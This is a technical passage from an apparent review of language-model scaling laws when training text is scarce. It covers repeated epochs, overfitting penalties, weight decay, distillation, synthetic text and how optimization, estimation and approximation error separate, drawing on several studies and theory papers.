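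The leading closed developers don't publish their token counts, so we can only estimate whether they are short of data. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations in 2024. If the largest budgets have grown fivefold a year since then, they are now near 10^27. At that budget, a compute-optimal dense model would use about 80 trillion tokens at Meta's ratio of 41 tokens per parameter. A very sparse model would use about 190 trillion at the ratio that the LessWrong post *On AI scaling* estimates, 220 tokens per active parameter. Demand is about as large as the whole supply of usable unique web text, and a developer with only DeepSeek's 45 trillion tokens would be short. At the same ratio of 220, a future run of 5 × 10^29 operations would use 4,300 trillion tokens, over ten times the effective stock.

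These figures are rough. Part of a modern budget goes to reinforcement learning, which needs no fresh web text, and developers also have private text, images and video. METR found that the loss of OpenAI's base models on held-out code fell faster after early 2026 than before, so a data shortage had not yet stopped their progress.

For many languages and specialist subjects, the shortage is already severe. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) notes that filtering one large web collection leaves on the order of 100 million tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian.

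### How much is a repeated token worth?

An epoch is one complete pass over the training text. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. They kept the form of the scaling law but replaced D with an effective number of tokens D′. If U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes after the first, then

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

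The constant R\* sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. When R is much smaller than R\*, D′ is close to U(1 + R), so repeated tokens count almost as much as new ones. As R grows, D′ approaches its upper limit of U(1 + R\*). The fit gave an R\* of about 15, which makes each pass worth about 6% less than the one before. The last column of the table gives the data term calculated from D′ with the exponent from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit.

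| Passes | Effective tokens, as a multiple of U | Value of the latest pass, relative to fresh text | Data term, relative to one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 0 | 0.36 |

Four times as much fresh text would reduce the data term to 0.60 of its single-pass value, so four passes over the same text do nearly as well. In a direct comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion tokens. This is the origin of the common advice that training for about four epochs on the same text works nearly as well as training on fresh text.

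The formula can't describe a loss that rises with more training, but the loss did rise in some of the runs. For example, models that made 44 passes over the data got worse partway through training, and the formula greatly underestimated their final loss.

### When repetition raises the loss

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the harm directly. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. After fitting the ordinary law to the single-epoch runs, they used it to predict the others as if every repeated token were fresh. The actual losses were higher, and the gap grew faster than in proportion to the number of repetitions. It was also wider for larger models and smaller datasets. They therefore added a penalty to the law:

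$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{\beta}} + P \, R \, \frac{N}{U}$$

A repeated token now lowers the data term as much as a fresh token would, but it also adds overfitting in proportion to the number of parameters per unique token. This version has one new constant, P, and explains 95% of the variation in loss among the multi-epoch runs, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. A more flexible version, with the penalty P R^δ (N/U^γ)^κ, explains over 99%. Its fitted exponents are δ = 1.675, κ = 1.345 and γ = 0.636.

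The next table applies the flexible version to 200 million unique tokens and two model sizes.

| Passes | Data term | Penalty, 250M model | Sum | Penalty, 500M model | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.406 | 0 | 1.406 | 0 | 1.406 |
| 2 | 1.046 | 0.005 | 1.051 | 0.013 | 1.059 |
| 4 | 0.777 | 0.033 | 0.810 | 0.083 | 0.860 |
| 8 | 0.578 | 0.135 | 0.713 | 0.343 | 0.921 |
| 16 | 0.430 | 0.484 | 0.914 | 1.229 | 1.659 |

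The smaller model does best with about eight passes over the text and the larger one with about five. Doubling the parameters lowers the parameter term by 0.12 nats, but the larger model can't be trained on the text as many times before its loss gets worse. With so little text and this training recipe, its best total loss is about the same as the smaller model's.

Lovelace and colleagues then tested the laws' recommendations. For three combinations of data and compute, they trained a model with the size and number of passes that each law predicted to be best. In each case, the largest model, trained for the fewest passes, had the lowest perplexity.

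| Unique tokens, compute | Ordinary law | Effective-data law | Law with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250M, 5 × 10^18 | 280M, 12 passes: 25.31 | 500M, 7 passes: 23.91 | 700M, 5 passes: 22.90 |
| 500M, 1 × 10^19 | 390M, 8 passes: 18.95 | 550M, 6 passes: 18.65 | 700M, 5 passes: 18.48 |
| 500M, 2 × 10^19 | 700M, 10 passes: 20.44 | 950M, 7 passes: 19.34 | 2.2B, 3 passes: 17.73 |

In the last row, the advantage over the ordinary law is 0.14 nats, far more than a wrong allocation adds to the loss when text is plentiful. With the two older laws, doubling the compute from the second row to the third made the model worse.

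### Why did two studies give opposite advice on model size?

Muennighoff and colleagues had advised developers to use most of their extra compute for more epochs and less of it for parameters. In their scaling law, surplus parameters lose value, as repeated tokens do. Parameters are surplus when N exceeds the compute-optimal size for the unique text, and a constant, R_N\*, sets how quickly their value decays. The fitted constant was about 5, against 15 for repeated tokens, and a lower constant means faster decay, so large models seemed a poor use of compute.

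Lovelace and colleagues traced this result to the constants of the underlying law, which Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from DeepMind's runs. Those runs used a different tokenizer and training code, and the borrowed law explained only 71% of the variation in Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch runs, where no data is repeated. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the law to these single-epoch runs, it explained 99%, and R_N\* rose from 5 to about 3,300. At that value, the law applies practically no discount to surplus parameters. The discount on large models had mostly been correcting for a poorly fitted baseline, and without it the effective-data law also favours larger models and fewer passes.

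The penalty law gives another reason to prefer larger models. At a fixed compute budget and a fixed amount of unique data U, the product of model size and number of passes is constant. The penalty grows more steeply with repetitions (exponent 1.675) than with parameters (1.345), so training a larger model for fewer passes reduces it.

The reanalysis doesn't explain all of Muennighoff and colleagues' results. They tested their advice in a large run with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 operations. A model with 27% fewer parameters than the ordinary law recommends, trained for more epochs, reached a lower loss than one of the recommended size. That run used about 300 times the compute of Lovelace and colleagues' largest test and had far fewer parameters per unique token. The newer advice therefore has better support for small datasets and large models, but the only direct test at the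 larger scale contradicts it.

Both studies repeat the entire training set, but developers often repeat only the best or scarcest part of it. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 experiments that mixed scarce text, such as German or mathematics, with plentiful fresh text. The best number of repetitions for the scarce text rose to 15 or 20, because the fresh text kept the model from overfitting. In a separate test of quality filters, accepting somewhat weaker text worked better than continuing to repeat the best. After 30 billion training tokens, a filter that kept the top 1% of documents gave a loss of 2.80, while one that kept the top 10% gave 2.33. Four epochs is therefore not a general limit, and a developer with plenty of ordinary text can repeat its best text much more often.

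### Stronger weight decay

How much a model overfits to repeated data depends on how it is trained, as well as on N and U. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each update, which makes it harder for a model to memorize individual passages. Most developers set it to 0.1. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it to 1.0 cut the penalty constant P by about 70%, although it raised the loss of single-epoch runs.

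Stronger weight decay also changes the recommended model size. For 250 million unique tokens and 10^19 operations, the penalty law's optimum is a 3-billion-parameter model with two passes at standard weight decay, and a 1-billion-parameter model with six passes at the stronger setting. The smaller model had a perplexity of 20.34, against 23.13 for the larger one. Large models with few passes therefore looked better partly because the standard weight decay was too weak for repeated text.

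Baron and colleagues found that holding weight decay fixed leads Lovelace and colleagues' law to predict that more compute can make the best achievable loss worse. For a dataset of 100 million tokens, the predicted loss stops falling at around 10^18 to 10^19 operations and then rises. This can't be a real limit, because a developer could always leave the extra compute unused. Baron and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay at 110 combinations of model size, data and epochs. The best weight decay grew roughly as N^0.40 R^0.66 / U^0.87, where R here counts all passes, so doubling the number of passes raises it by about 58%. By using these settings and averaging several models, they reduced the loss to 3.27 at 10^19 operations and below 3.20 at 10^20, while the older recipe got no lower than 3.35.

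Other changes to training also help. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) hid random tokens in the input and trained the model to predict the next token from both the complete and the damaged text. Added to strong weight decay, this had the same effect as training on about 1.3 times as much unique text. The paper also showed that strong weight decay removes most of the advantage on small datasets reported for diffusion language models, which learn by filling in masked tokens. At 257 million parameters, the diffusion model had reached a loss of 3.60, against 3.88 for the ordinary model. With strong weight decay in both, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42.

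### What could unlimited compute do with fixed data?

Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked in *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute* how low the loss can go when text is the only limit. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens of web text. With standard weight decay, training for more epochs or adding parameters eventually raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best weight decay for the largest models was 3.2, over 30 times the usual value. When they tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of epochs, larger models always had lower loss. Their fitted scaling law predicts a loss of 3.43 nats for a single model of unlimited size.

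Kim and colleagues then trained several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each model makes somewhat different errors, and averaging partly cancels them. Running an ensemble of eight takes eight times as much compute as running one member, so they also tried distillation. They had the ensemble generate text without a prompt and trained a single new model on a mixture of that text and the original.

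| Predictor, trained on 200 million unique tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Best result with standard weight decay | 3.75 |
| One 300M model with tuned weight decay | 3.57 |
| One 300M model, distilled from a single 300M model | about 3.43 |
| Single model of unlimited size (extrapolated) | 3.43 |
| One 300M model, distilled from eight 300M models | 3.36 |
| Eight 300M models, averaged | 3.32 |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size (extrapolated) | 3.17 |

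The distilled model has the same number of parameters as the directly trained one, but its loss is 0.21 nats lower. A 300-million-parameter network can therefore predict much better than the best one direct training produced, so at least 0.21 nats of the directly trained model's excess loss was not approximation error. Distillation used no new human text. On this little data, it also helped more than unlimited parameters would have, since the extrapolated gain from size alone is 0.14 nats.

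This is one of the clearest separations of approximation error from the other errors in a language model, but it comes from an extreme case. The model had only 0.7 unique tokens per parameter, so its estimation error should be large. A heavily overtrained model has thousands, so distillation may have much less error to remove. Kim and colleagues repeated the main comparison at up to 1.6 billion tokens and still found that the standard recipe would need about five times as much data to match their full recipe. Their fitted curves suggest that this factor would hold at larger scales, but they describe the curves as noisy.

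Baron and colleagues also estimated that adding a second model to form an ensemble becomes worthwhile once the compute budget exceeds about 1.4 × 10^4 × U^1.9 operations, where U is the number of tokens in the dataset. That threshold is 2 × 10^19 operations for 100 million tokens. For 15 trillion tokens it would be about 10^29, although this is a very long extrapolation because their largest dataset had only 400 million. If the estimate is even roughly right, ensembles are mainly useful to developers with little text.

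### Separating undertraining from overfitting

Single-pass runs can't separate the estimation and optimization errors in the data term, but repetition lets researchers vary the amount of text and the number of updates independently. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, use this in a law with one term for model size, one for the total number of tokens processed, T, and one for overfitting:

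$$h = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{T^{\beta}} + c\,\frac{N^{\gamma}}{U^{\delta}}, \qquad L = E + (L_0 - E)\,\frac{h}{1+h}$$

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and the fraction h/(1 + h) keeps the prediction between E and L₀. When h is small, the loss is close to a sum of the three terms, which correspond loosely to approximation, optimization and estimation error. The law predicted held-out runs better than competing laws in 16 of 18 tests, which covered images and physics as well as text. Only one of the five published language-model datasets in those tests, from Muennighoff and colleagues, has repeated text, so the evidence for this separation in language models is still limited.

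The law also implies that, with fixed data, increasing model size beyond some point worsens the result even with unlimited compute. Kim and colleagues found no such point once they tuned weight decay for each model. The two results are compatible because Bryant and Liu fit their constants to one training recipe at a time. Their fitted overfitting term therefore measures how badly a particular recipe handles scarce data, not the smallest estimation error that any recipe could reach.

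Even with strong weight decay, the effects of model size and data on loss are not additive. Xu and colleagues compared models trained on 100 to 400 million unique tokens and found that the increase in loss from having less text grew with model size. Under the ordinary scaling law, that increase would be the same for every model. So when text is scarce, splitting the loss into a parameter term and a data term is only approximate.

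### Compute-bound, data-bound and model-bound training

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, treat repeated and rewritten text in the same way. They call both "derived" tokens. If D is the number of fresh tokens and D′ now stands for the number of derived ones, their law is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D + \eta D')^{\beta}}$$

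The token-effectiveness function η is the value of a derived token relative to a fresh one. It is 1 if the two are equally useful and 0 if the derived token is useless. To measure it, they fitted the ordinary law to single-pass runs and then found the η that reproduced the loss of each run with derived tokens. It fell as they added more derived text, and it was lower for larger models and for models that already had more fresh tokens per parameter. They summarized the pattern with two formulas, where r = D′/D:

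$$\eta = \frac{R^{*}}{r}\left(1 - e^{-r/R^{*}}\right), \qquad R^{*} = K \left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{\rho} N^{\sigma}$$

As r grows, ηD′ approaches R\*D, so derived text can add the equivalent of at most R\* times the fresh text. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula is the special case in which R\* is the same for every model. For repetition, the fit gave ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41, so R\* shrinks as either the model or its supply of fresh text grows. Letting R\* vary reduced the prediction error on multi-epoch runs from 0.028 to 0.020 in log loss.

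The law defines three loss levels for a model of a given size. The first is its loss after one pass over the fresh text. The second is the loss it would approach with unlimited derived tokens, and the third is the loss it would approach with unlimited fresh tokens, E + A/N^α. Between the first and second levels, training is compute-bound, and more passes still help. Between the second and third, it is data-bound, and only new text helps. At the third, it is model-bound, and only a larger model helps.

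The table applies the published constants to models with 20 fresh tokens per parameter. The width of each region is how far the loss can fall within it, in nats.

| Parameters | R\* for repetition | R\* for paraphrases | Width of compute-bound region | Width of data-bound region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30M | 13.6 | 35 | 1.74 | 0.78 |
| 600M | 4.0 | 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 7B (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

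Repetition can remove most of the data term for small models, but only about a third of it for a 7-billion-parameter model, where removing the rest requires new text. For a model with Llama 3 8B's size and 1,875 tokens per parameter, R\* would be only 0.2, so unlimited repetition would help as much as adding 20% more new text.

The regions are not named for the largest source of error. "Data-bound" means that more passes no longer help, and a data-bound model can still have a parameter term larger than its data term. The 7-billion-parameter model in the table has a parameter term of 0.34 nats and a data term of 0.16 after unlimited repetition, so it would be parameter-limited even though its developer would be short of data.

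### How far can the three regions be extrapolated?

Qin and colleagues trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens, plus up to 120 billion derived tokens. Extrapolating the law, they conclude that four epochs are right only for models of about 3 billion parameters trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and that larger models should train for fewer epochs.

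For Muennighoff and colleagues' model with 8.7 billion parameters and 44 billion unique tokens, Qin and colleagues' constants give an R\* of 2.4. The law then predicts that four passes over the data are worth as much as 2.7 passes of fresh text, and that the loss is about 0.04 nats, or 2%, higher than with all-fresh text. The measured difference was 0.5%. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different text and training recipes, but it suggests that the law underestimates the value of repetition for large models.

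The fit's accuracy is also a concern. When Qin and colleagues fitted the law only to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and used it to predict the losses of the larger ones, the typical error was about 8% of the loss. At a loss of 2.7 nats, that is over 0.2 nats, more than twice the width of the compute-bound region for a 7-billion-parameter model, although they regard the extrapolation as successful. The constants also depend on which runs they leave out. Dropping 15 of 356 runs as outliers raised β from about 0.30 to 0.44.

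The experiments also used a fixed batch of about two million tokens per update. One pass over a dataset of 30 million tokens therefore gives only 14 updates, which barely trains a model. Extra passes over such small datasets must reduce optimization error as well as estimation error, which may make repetition look more valuable for small models and exaggerate how much its value declines with model size. The finding that derived text helps less as models and datasets grow is well supported up to 600 million parameters, but the recommended numbers of epochs for larger models are much less certain.

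### Can synthetic text replace fresh text?

Qin and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to paraphrase each document up to 16 times, as questions, tables, FAQs, or mathematical or encyclopedic text. At 20 tokens per parameter, training on the paraphrases was clearly better than repeating the original documents for models below about 50 million parameters, and clearly worse for models above about 190 million. When the results are extrapolated to 7 billion parameters, the paraphrases have almost no value.

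The choice of paraphrasing model may explain part of this decline. The paraphrasing model was larger than every model trained on its text, so it could pass on knowledge from its own training data as well as rearrange the documents. A 7-billion-parameter model would have less to learn from it. The study used only one paraphrasing model, so we can't tell whether the limit comes from paraphrasing itself or from this model. The study also doesn't count the compute used to write the paraphrases.

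Other work has been more favourable. Qin and colleagues cite one study in which rephrased web pages made pretraining about three times as fast, and another in which a mixture with about 30% rephrased text made it five to ten times as fast. But faster training is a different benefit from a lower final loss. Text that is easier to learn helps when compute is limited, whereas a developer who is short of text needs information that the model can't get from further passes over the existing data.

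Text generated by a model that has seen only the original dataset can't add new information about the world, but it can help a student model learn more from that dataset. Distillation had this effect in Kim and colleagues' experiments, where students trained on a mixture of real and generated text without the decline in quality that some studies of self-generated data report. New information can come from a teacher trained on other text or from an outside check, such as a test that generated code has to pass.

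Real text from another field is also a partial substitute. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code to a limited supply of English roughly doubled the effective number of tokens, even when they tested the models only on natural-language tasks. They measured task performance, not loss on English text, so the result doesn't show that code reduces the same data term. Still, a developer who wants a useful model can make up for a large part of a shortage by combining code, repeated text and good synthetic text. The controlled experiments on synthetic text by Kim, Qin and their colleagues used only small models, and Qin and colleagues didn't test combinations of several methods.

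## How much of the error comes from unfinished or imperfect optimization?

When training makes a single pass over the text, the data term B/D^β includes both estimation error and optimization error. The optimization error determines how much the loss could fall with better training on the same text.

### What the data term measures

Hoffmann and colleagues set out the problem in an appendix to their 2022 paper. They write f_N for the best transformer with N parameters and f̂ for the one that best fits D training tokens. A single pass over the text produces neither of these, so they write f̄ for the model that it does produce. With f\* for the ideal predictor, the loss is

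$$L(\bar f) = L(f^*) + \left[L(f_N) - L(f^*)\right] + \left[L(\bar f) - L(f_N)\right]$$

The first bracket corresponds to the parameter term of the fitted law and the second to the data term. Inserting f̂ would split the second bracket into estimation error, L(f̂) − L(f_N), and optimization error, L(f̄) − L(f̂). But nobody can compute f̂ for a deep network, so Hoffmann and colleagues left the second bracket as a single term. They expected it to shrink no faster than 1/D^{1/2}, the best general rate for stochastic gradient descent.

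For a large network, f̂ is a poor benchmark anyway, because it may memorize its training text and predict new text worse than f̄, which would make the optimization error negative. A more useful definition of optimization error is the error that better training could remove without new text or more parameters. If a training recipe beats the usual one with the same N and the same text, the improvement is a lower bound on this error. By distilling an ensemble, for example, Kim and colleagues found at least 0.21 nats of optimization error in a small model trained on very little text.

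Nobody has observed f_N either, so the parameter term may also contain some optimization error.

### Fresh data against reused data

One way to separate the two jobs of a token is to hold the number of updates fixed and vary the number of distinct examples. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, did this for image classifiers. They trained each network twice with the same code, once for 100 epochs on 50,000 images and once for a single pass over 5 million. The error of the first network is then

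$$\text{error}_{\text{reused}} = \text{error}_{\text{fresh}} + \left(\text{error}_{\text{reused}} - \text{error}_{\text{fresh}}\right)$$

and they call the bracket the bootstrap error. Across 500 randomly chosen architectures, the two final errors were often within 3% of each other, although one network had seen 100 times as many distinct images. Most of the benefit of a longer run therefore came from the updates. A larger dataset did help, but mainly because the network could train for longer before it had fitted every image and stopped improving.

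Another of their experiments compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one that can represent every function the convolutional network can. The fully connected network therefore can't have more approximation error, but it did worse on new images. It also learned more slowly when every training image was fresh, so its problem was optimization, and its error doesn't show how well the best function in its hypothesis class would do.

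These results don't carry over directly to language models. Nakkiran and colleagues measured one minus the probability assigned to the correct label, and the two networks stayed close on that measure. The networks diverged drastically on log loss, the measure used for language models, because a network trained to convergence on reused images becomes overconfident. The gap was also larger with small samples, and such a gap can be large even in linear regression.

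For language, the nearest equivalent is Muennighoff and colleagues' comparison of four passes over 44 billion tokens with one pass over 178 billion. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted scaling law, going from 44 to 178 billion fresh tokens lowers the data term from 0.267 to 0.160 nats. The four-pass model's final loss was only 0.5% higher than the single-pass model's, or about 0.013 nats, so repetition achieved nearly nine tenths of the predicted reduction. This suggests that at least a third of the data term after one pass over the 44 billion tokens was optimization error, though the estimate is rough because the law's constants come from other data.

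More passes over the data would reveal more optimization error, but probably not much more in a heavily overtrained model. Under Qin and colleagues' law, unlimited repetition would remove less than a tenth of the data term for a model with Llama 3 8B's size and training. That is a long extrapolation, but a small gain makes sense because a model that has already made millions of updates has less to gain from repeating the data. The figure also depends on the training recipe, and a better one could extract more from the same text.

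### Splitting tokens into batches and steps

The number of tokens in a run is the batch size M, in tokens per update, times the number of updates K. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the direction in which the weights should move, but it leaves fewer updates for the same tokens. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, gives each factor its own term:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{M^{\mu}} + \frac{c}{K^{\nu}}, \qquad D = MK$$

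The usual data term follows if the developer always picks the best batch size. With K = D/M, the last two terms become bM^{−μ} + cM^{ν}D^{−ν}. Setting the derivative with respect to M to zero gives

$$\frac{\mu b}{M^{\mu}} = \frac{\nu c}{K^{\nu}} \qquad \text{so that} \qquad M^* = \left(\frac{\mu b}{\nu c}\right)^{\frac{1}{\mu+\nu}} D^{\frac{\nu}{\mu+\nu}}$$

Substituting M\* back makes both terms proportional to the same power of D, and their sum is B/D^β with

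$$\beta = \frac{\mu\nu}{\mu+\nu}$$

The single data term therefore sums two effects, gradient noise and too few updates, which cannot be told apart once developers tune the batch size.

Schaipp fitted the law to 246 training runs of models with 59 million to 1.1 billion parameters, and found μ = 0.139 and ν = 0.182. With these values, the best batch size for 100 billion tokens is about 1.1 million tokens, which allows 89,000 updates. The noise term is then 0.71 nats, 1.3 times the step term of 0.54 nats. In a second set of runs, the noise term was 2.2 times the step term.

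The ratio of the two terms is more believable than their sizes. Together they come to 1.24 nats, six times the data term of the refitted 2022 law at the same number of tokens. The fit puts E at practically zero, so the other terms include loss that comes from the entropy of text. Fitting the usual law directly to the same runs gives E = 1.26 and a data exponent of 0.336, whereas the exponent derived from μ and ν is 0.079. Schaipp reports these discrepancies and recommends the law more for choosing batch sizes, where it agrees well with earlier work, than for choosing model sizes.

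The law also doesn't isolate estimation error, because it has no term for the number of distinct tokens. Bryant and Liu's law has such a term, but it requires runs with repeated text. The batch-size experiments show that any batch size within a roughly fourfold range wastes at most 5% of the compute, so a developer who chooses the batch size with ordinary care loses little.

### A case that mathematicians can solve

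Theory can give the size of each error in linear regression. *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies inputs with infinitely many independent directions of variation, where direction i has variance i^{−a} for some a > 1. A few directions vary a lot and the rest vary little, somewhat as a few words in a language are common and most are rare. The model has one weight for each of N random combinations of these directions, and stochastic gradient descent fits the weights in one pass over D examples.

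Each update shrinks the remaining error in direction i by a factor of about 1 − ηi^{−a}, where η is the step size. After D updates, training has learned the directions with i^{−a} above roughly 1/(ηD), which are the first k = (ηD)^{1/a}. Everything after direction k is still unlearned, and its total variance is about k^{−(a−1)}. Noise in the labels, with variance σ², adds an error of about σ²/D for each direction that training has learned. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess error is

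$$\underbrace{N^{-(a-1)}}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{(\eta D)^{-(a-1)/a}}_{\text{unfinished optimization}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2\,\frac{\min\{N,\,(\eta D)^{1/a}\}}{D}}_{\text{noise}}$$

Once the model has learned all N directions, the middle term is negligible and the last term is σ²N/D, the ordinary estimation error of least squares. The table uses a = 2, σ² = 1, η = 1 and N = 1,000, with all other constants equal to one.

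| Examples | Directions learned | Approximation | Unfinished optimization | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 0.0010 | 0.0032 | 0.0032 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 0.0010 | negligible | 0.0001 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 0.0010 | negligible | 0.00001 |

Approximation error dominates once D is well above N^a, which is a million examples here. Below that point, with a constant η, the errors from unfinished optimization and noise are equally large and fall at the same rate. They therefore merge into one data term, and fitting loss against N and D can't separate them. Lin and colleagues describe the noise as strictly higher order, which would make it negligible compared with the other terms, but their formula supports this only above N^a.

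Changing the step size can shift the balance between error from unfinished optimization and error from noise. With 10,000 examples and η = 0.01, training learns only 10 directions, so the error from unfinished optimization rises from 0.01 to 0.1, while the error from noise falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The balance also depends on the task. If the target relies mostly on the high-variance directions, noise is the largest source of error in a large model trained with too high a step size, and lowering the step size restores the usual two-term law.

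Lin and colleagues suggest that language models follow such a clean law because a single pass over the data leaves them underfitted, which keeps the noise small. That would also explain why the law failed in Muennighoff and colleagues' runs with repeated text. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) extends the analysis to several passes, treating the number of updates and the number of examples as separate quantities.

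The theory matches real language models only qualitatively. It implies a data exponent of α/(1 + α), which is 0.258 for the refitted α of 0.348, but the refitted data exponent β is 0.366.

### When does the choice of algorithm matter?

*4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Paquette, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) analyses a similar regression without label noise, so the only noise comes from the random choice of examples in each batch. The loss has four parts. The first depends only on N and measures the capacity of the model. The second depends only on D and measures the directions not yet learned. The third is the noise of stochastic gradient descent. The fourth depends on both N and D, and arises because a small model represents the important directions in a distorted form that is slow to learn.

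Which parts matter depends on how fast the variances of the inputs and the weights of the target fall off. At the compute-optimal size, two of the parts balance:

| Phase | Parts that balance at the optimum | Does the noise of gradient descent matter? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Unlearned directions and capacity | No |
| II | Unlearned directions and distortion | No |
| III | Noise and distortion | Yes |
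| IV | Noise, and either capacity or unlearned directions | Yes |

A different algorithm could improve the compute-optimal curve in the last two phases. Removing the noise would not change the curve in the first two, though a method that learns the weak directions faster might still help.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size grows as the square root of compute. The same exponent appears in Phase III and in parts of Phases I and IV, so we can't infer from it which phase language models are in or whether noise matters. Paquette and colleagues also found that training through the distorted part is never the best use of a fixed compute budget, because a larger model always does better. Where distortion matters, a compute-optimal model therefore stops with error that further training would slowly remove, and overtraining removes it. The additive law has no term for this error.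 The four parts reduce to the familiar two only in Phase I.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of scaling. Scaling is resolution-limited when more data or parameters let a model divide the space of inputs into finer regions. Halving the width of a region in d dimensions takes 2^d times as many examples, so the exponent is usually well below one and depends on the data. Scaling is variance-limited when the model is already close to its limit and only random fluctuations remain, which shrink as 1/D. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) shows that the two occur together. Whichever of N and D is the bottleneck has the small, data-dependent exponent, and the other has an exponent of one. In an overtrained model, N is the bottleneck, so the predicted exponent for D is one. In the table above, the noise starts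 to fall as 1/D at exactly the point where N becomes the bottleneck.

For a heavily overtrained language model, N is the bottleneck, so the data term should eventually fall as 1/D, far faster than D^{−0.37}. Sardana and colleagues' fitted data exponent rose from 0.13 to 0.24 as they added runs with more tokens per parameter, but it was still far below 1, and the other constants changed as well. If the faster decline occurs, overtrained models have even less estimation and optimization error than the usual law predicts.

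### What better optimizers gain

The most direct test is to train the same network on the same tokens with a better optimizer. Most developers have used AdamW, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and scales its update separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon and SOAP treat each weight matrix as a whole. Muon makes each update equally strong in all the directions a matrix can act on, so the matrix doesn't learn more slowly in directions where the gradient is weak.

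Many papers have reported that a new optimizer halves the compute needed for training. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that the baselines were poorly tuned. They found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as those reported for most of the new optimizers. They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers with equal care, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters trained on 20 to 160 tokens per parameter.

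No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW, measured by the tokens needed to reach a given loss. The methods that work on whole matrices were the fastest, but their speedup over AdamW shrank from 1.4 times for the smallest models to 1.1 times for the largest. Of these methods, Muon was the best at low ratios of tokens to parameters, but Soap and Kron overtook it at 160 tokens per parameter.

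We can use the refitted law to convert these speed-ups into nats if we assume that a faster optimizer acts like extra tokens. A 1.4× speed-up cuts the data term by 12%, which is about 0.09 nats for a 130-million-parameter model with 20 tokens per parameter. A 1.1× speed-up cuts it by 3.4%, which is only 0.005 nats for a 1.2-billion-parameter model with 160 tokens per parameter, compared with a parameter term of 0.34 nats.

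Other comparisons found larger gains. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) reports that one team matched AdamW with Muon at 52% of the compute, and that another kept a steady 1.4-fold advantage up to 1.4 billion parameters by scaling the hyperparameters carefully. Wen and colleagues note that the first team tested only compute-optimal runs. The second team's result suggests that the decline Wen and colleagues saw may come partly from their tuning at larger sizes, where they extrapolated the settings from smaller models.

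*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports that Muon reached a loss of 2.635 with 1.55 times less compute than AdamW, and that MuonMD, a variant that handles the length and direction of weight vectors separately, did so with 2.01 times less. Loss in that study fell with compute C roughly as C^{−0.05}, so with MuonMD's compute AdamW would have finished about 0.09 nats higher. At least that much of AdamW's loss was avoidable, although the figure depends on how well AdamW was tuned.

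Developers have started to act on this evidence. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with a version of Muon, a choice that Wen and colleagues call an exception among large models of the time.

### Does the optimizer change the exponent?

If an optimizer's speed-up over AdamW is the same at every scale, it changes only the constants of the scaling law, whereas a speed-up that grows with scale would mean a larger exponent.

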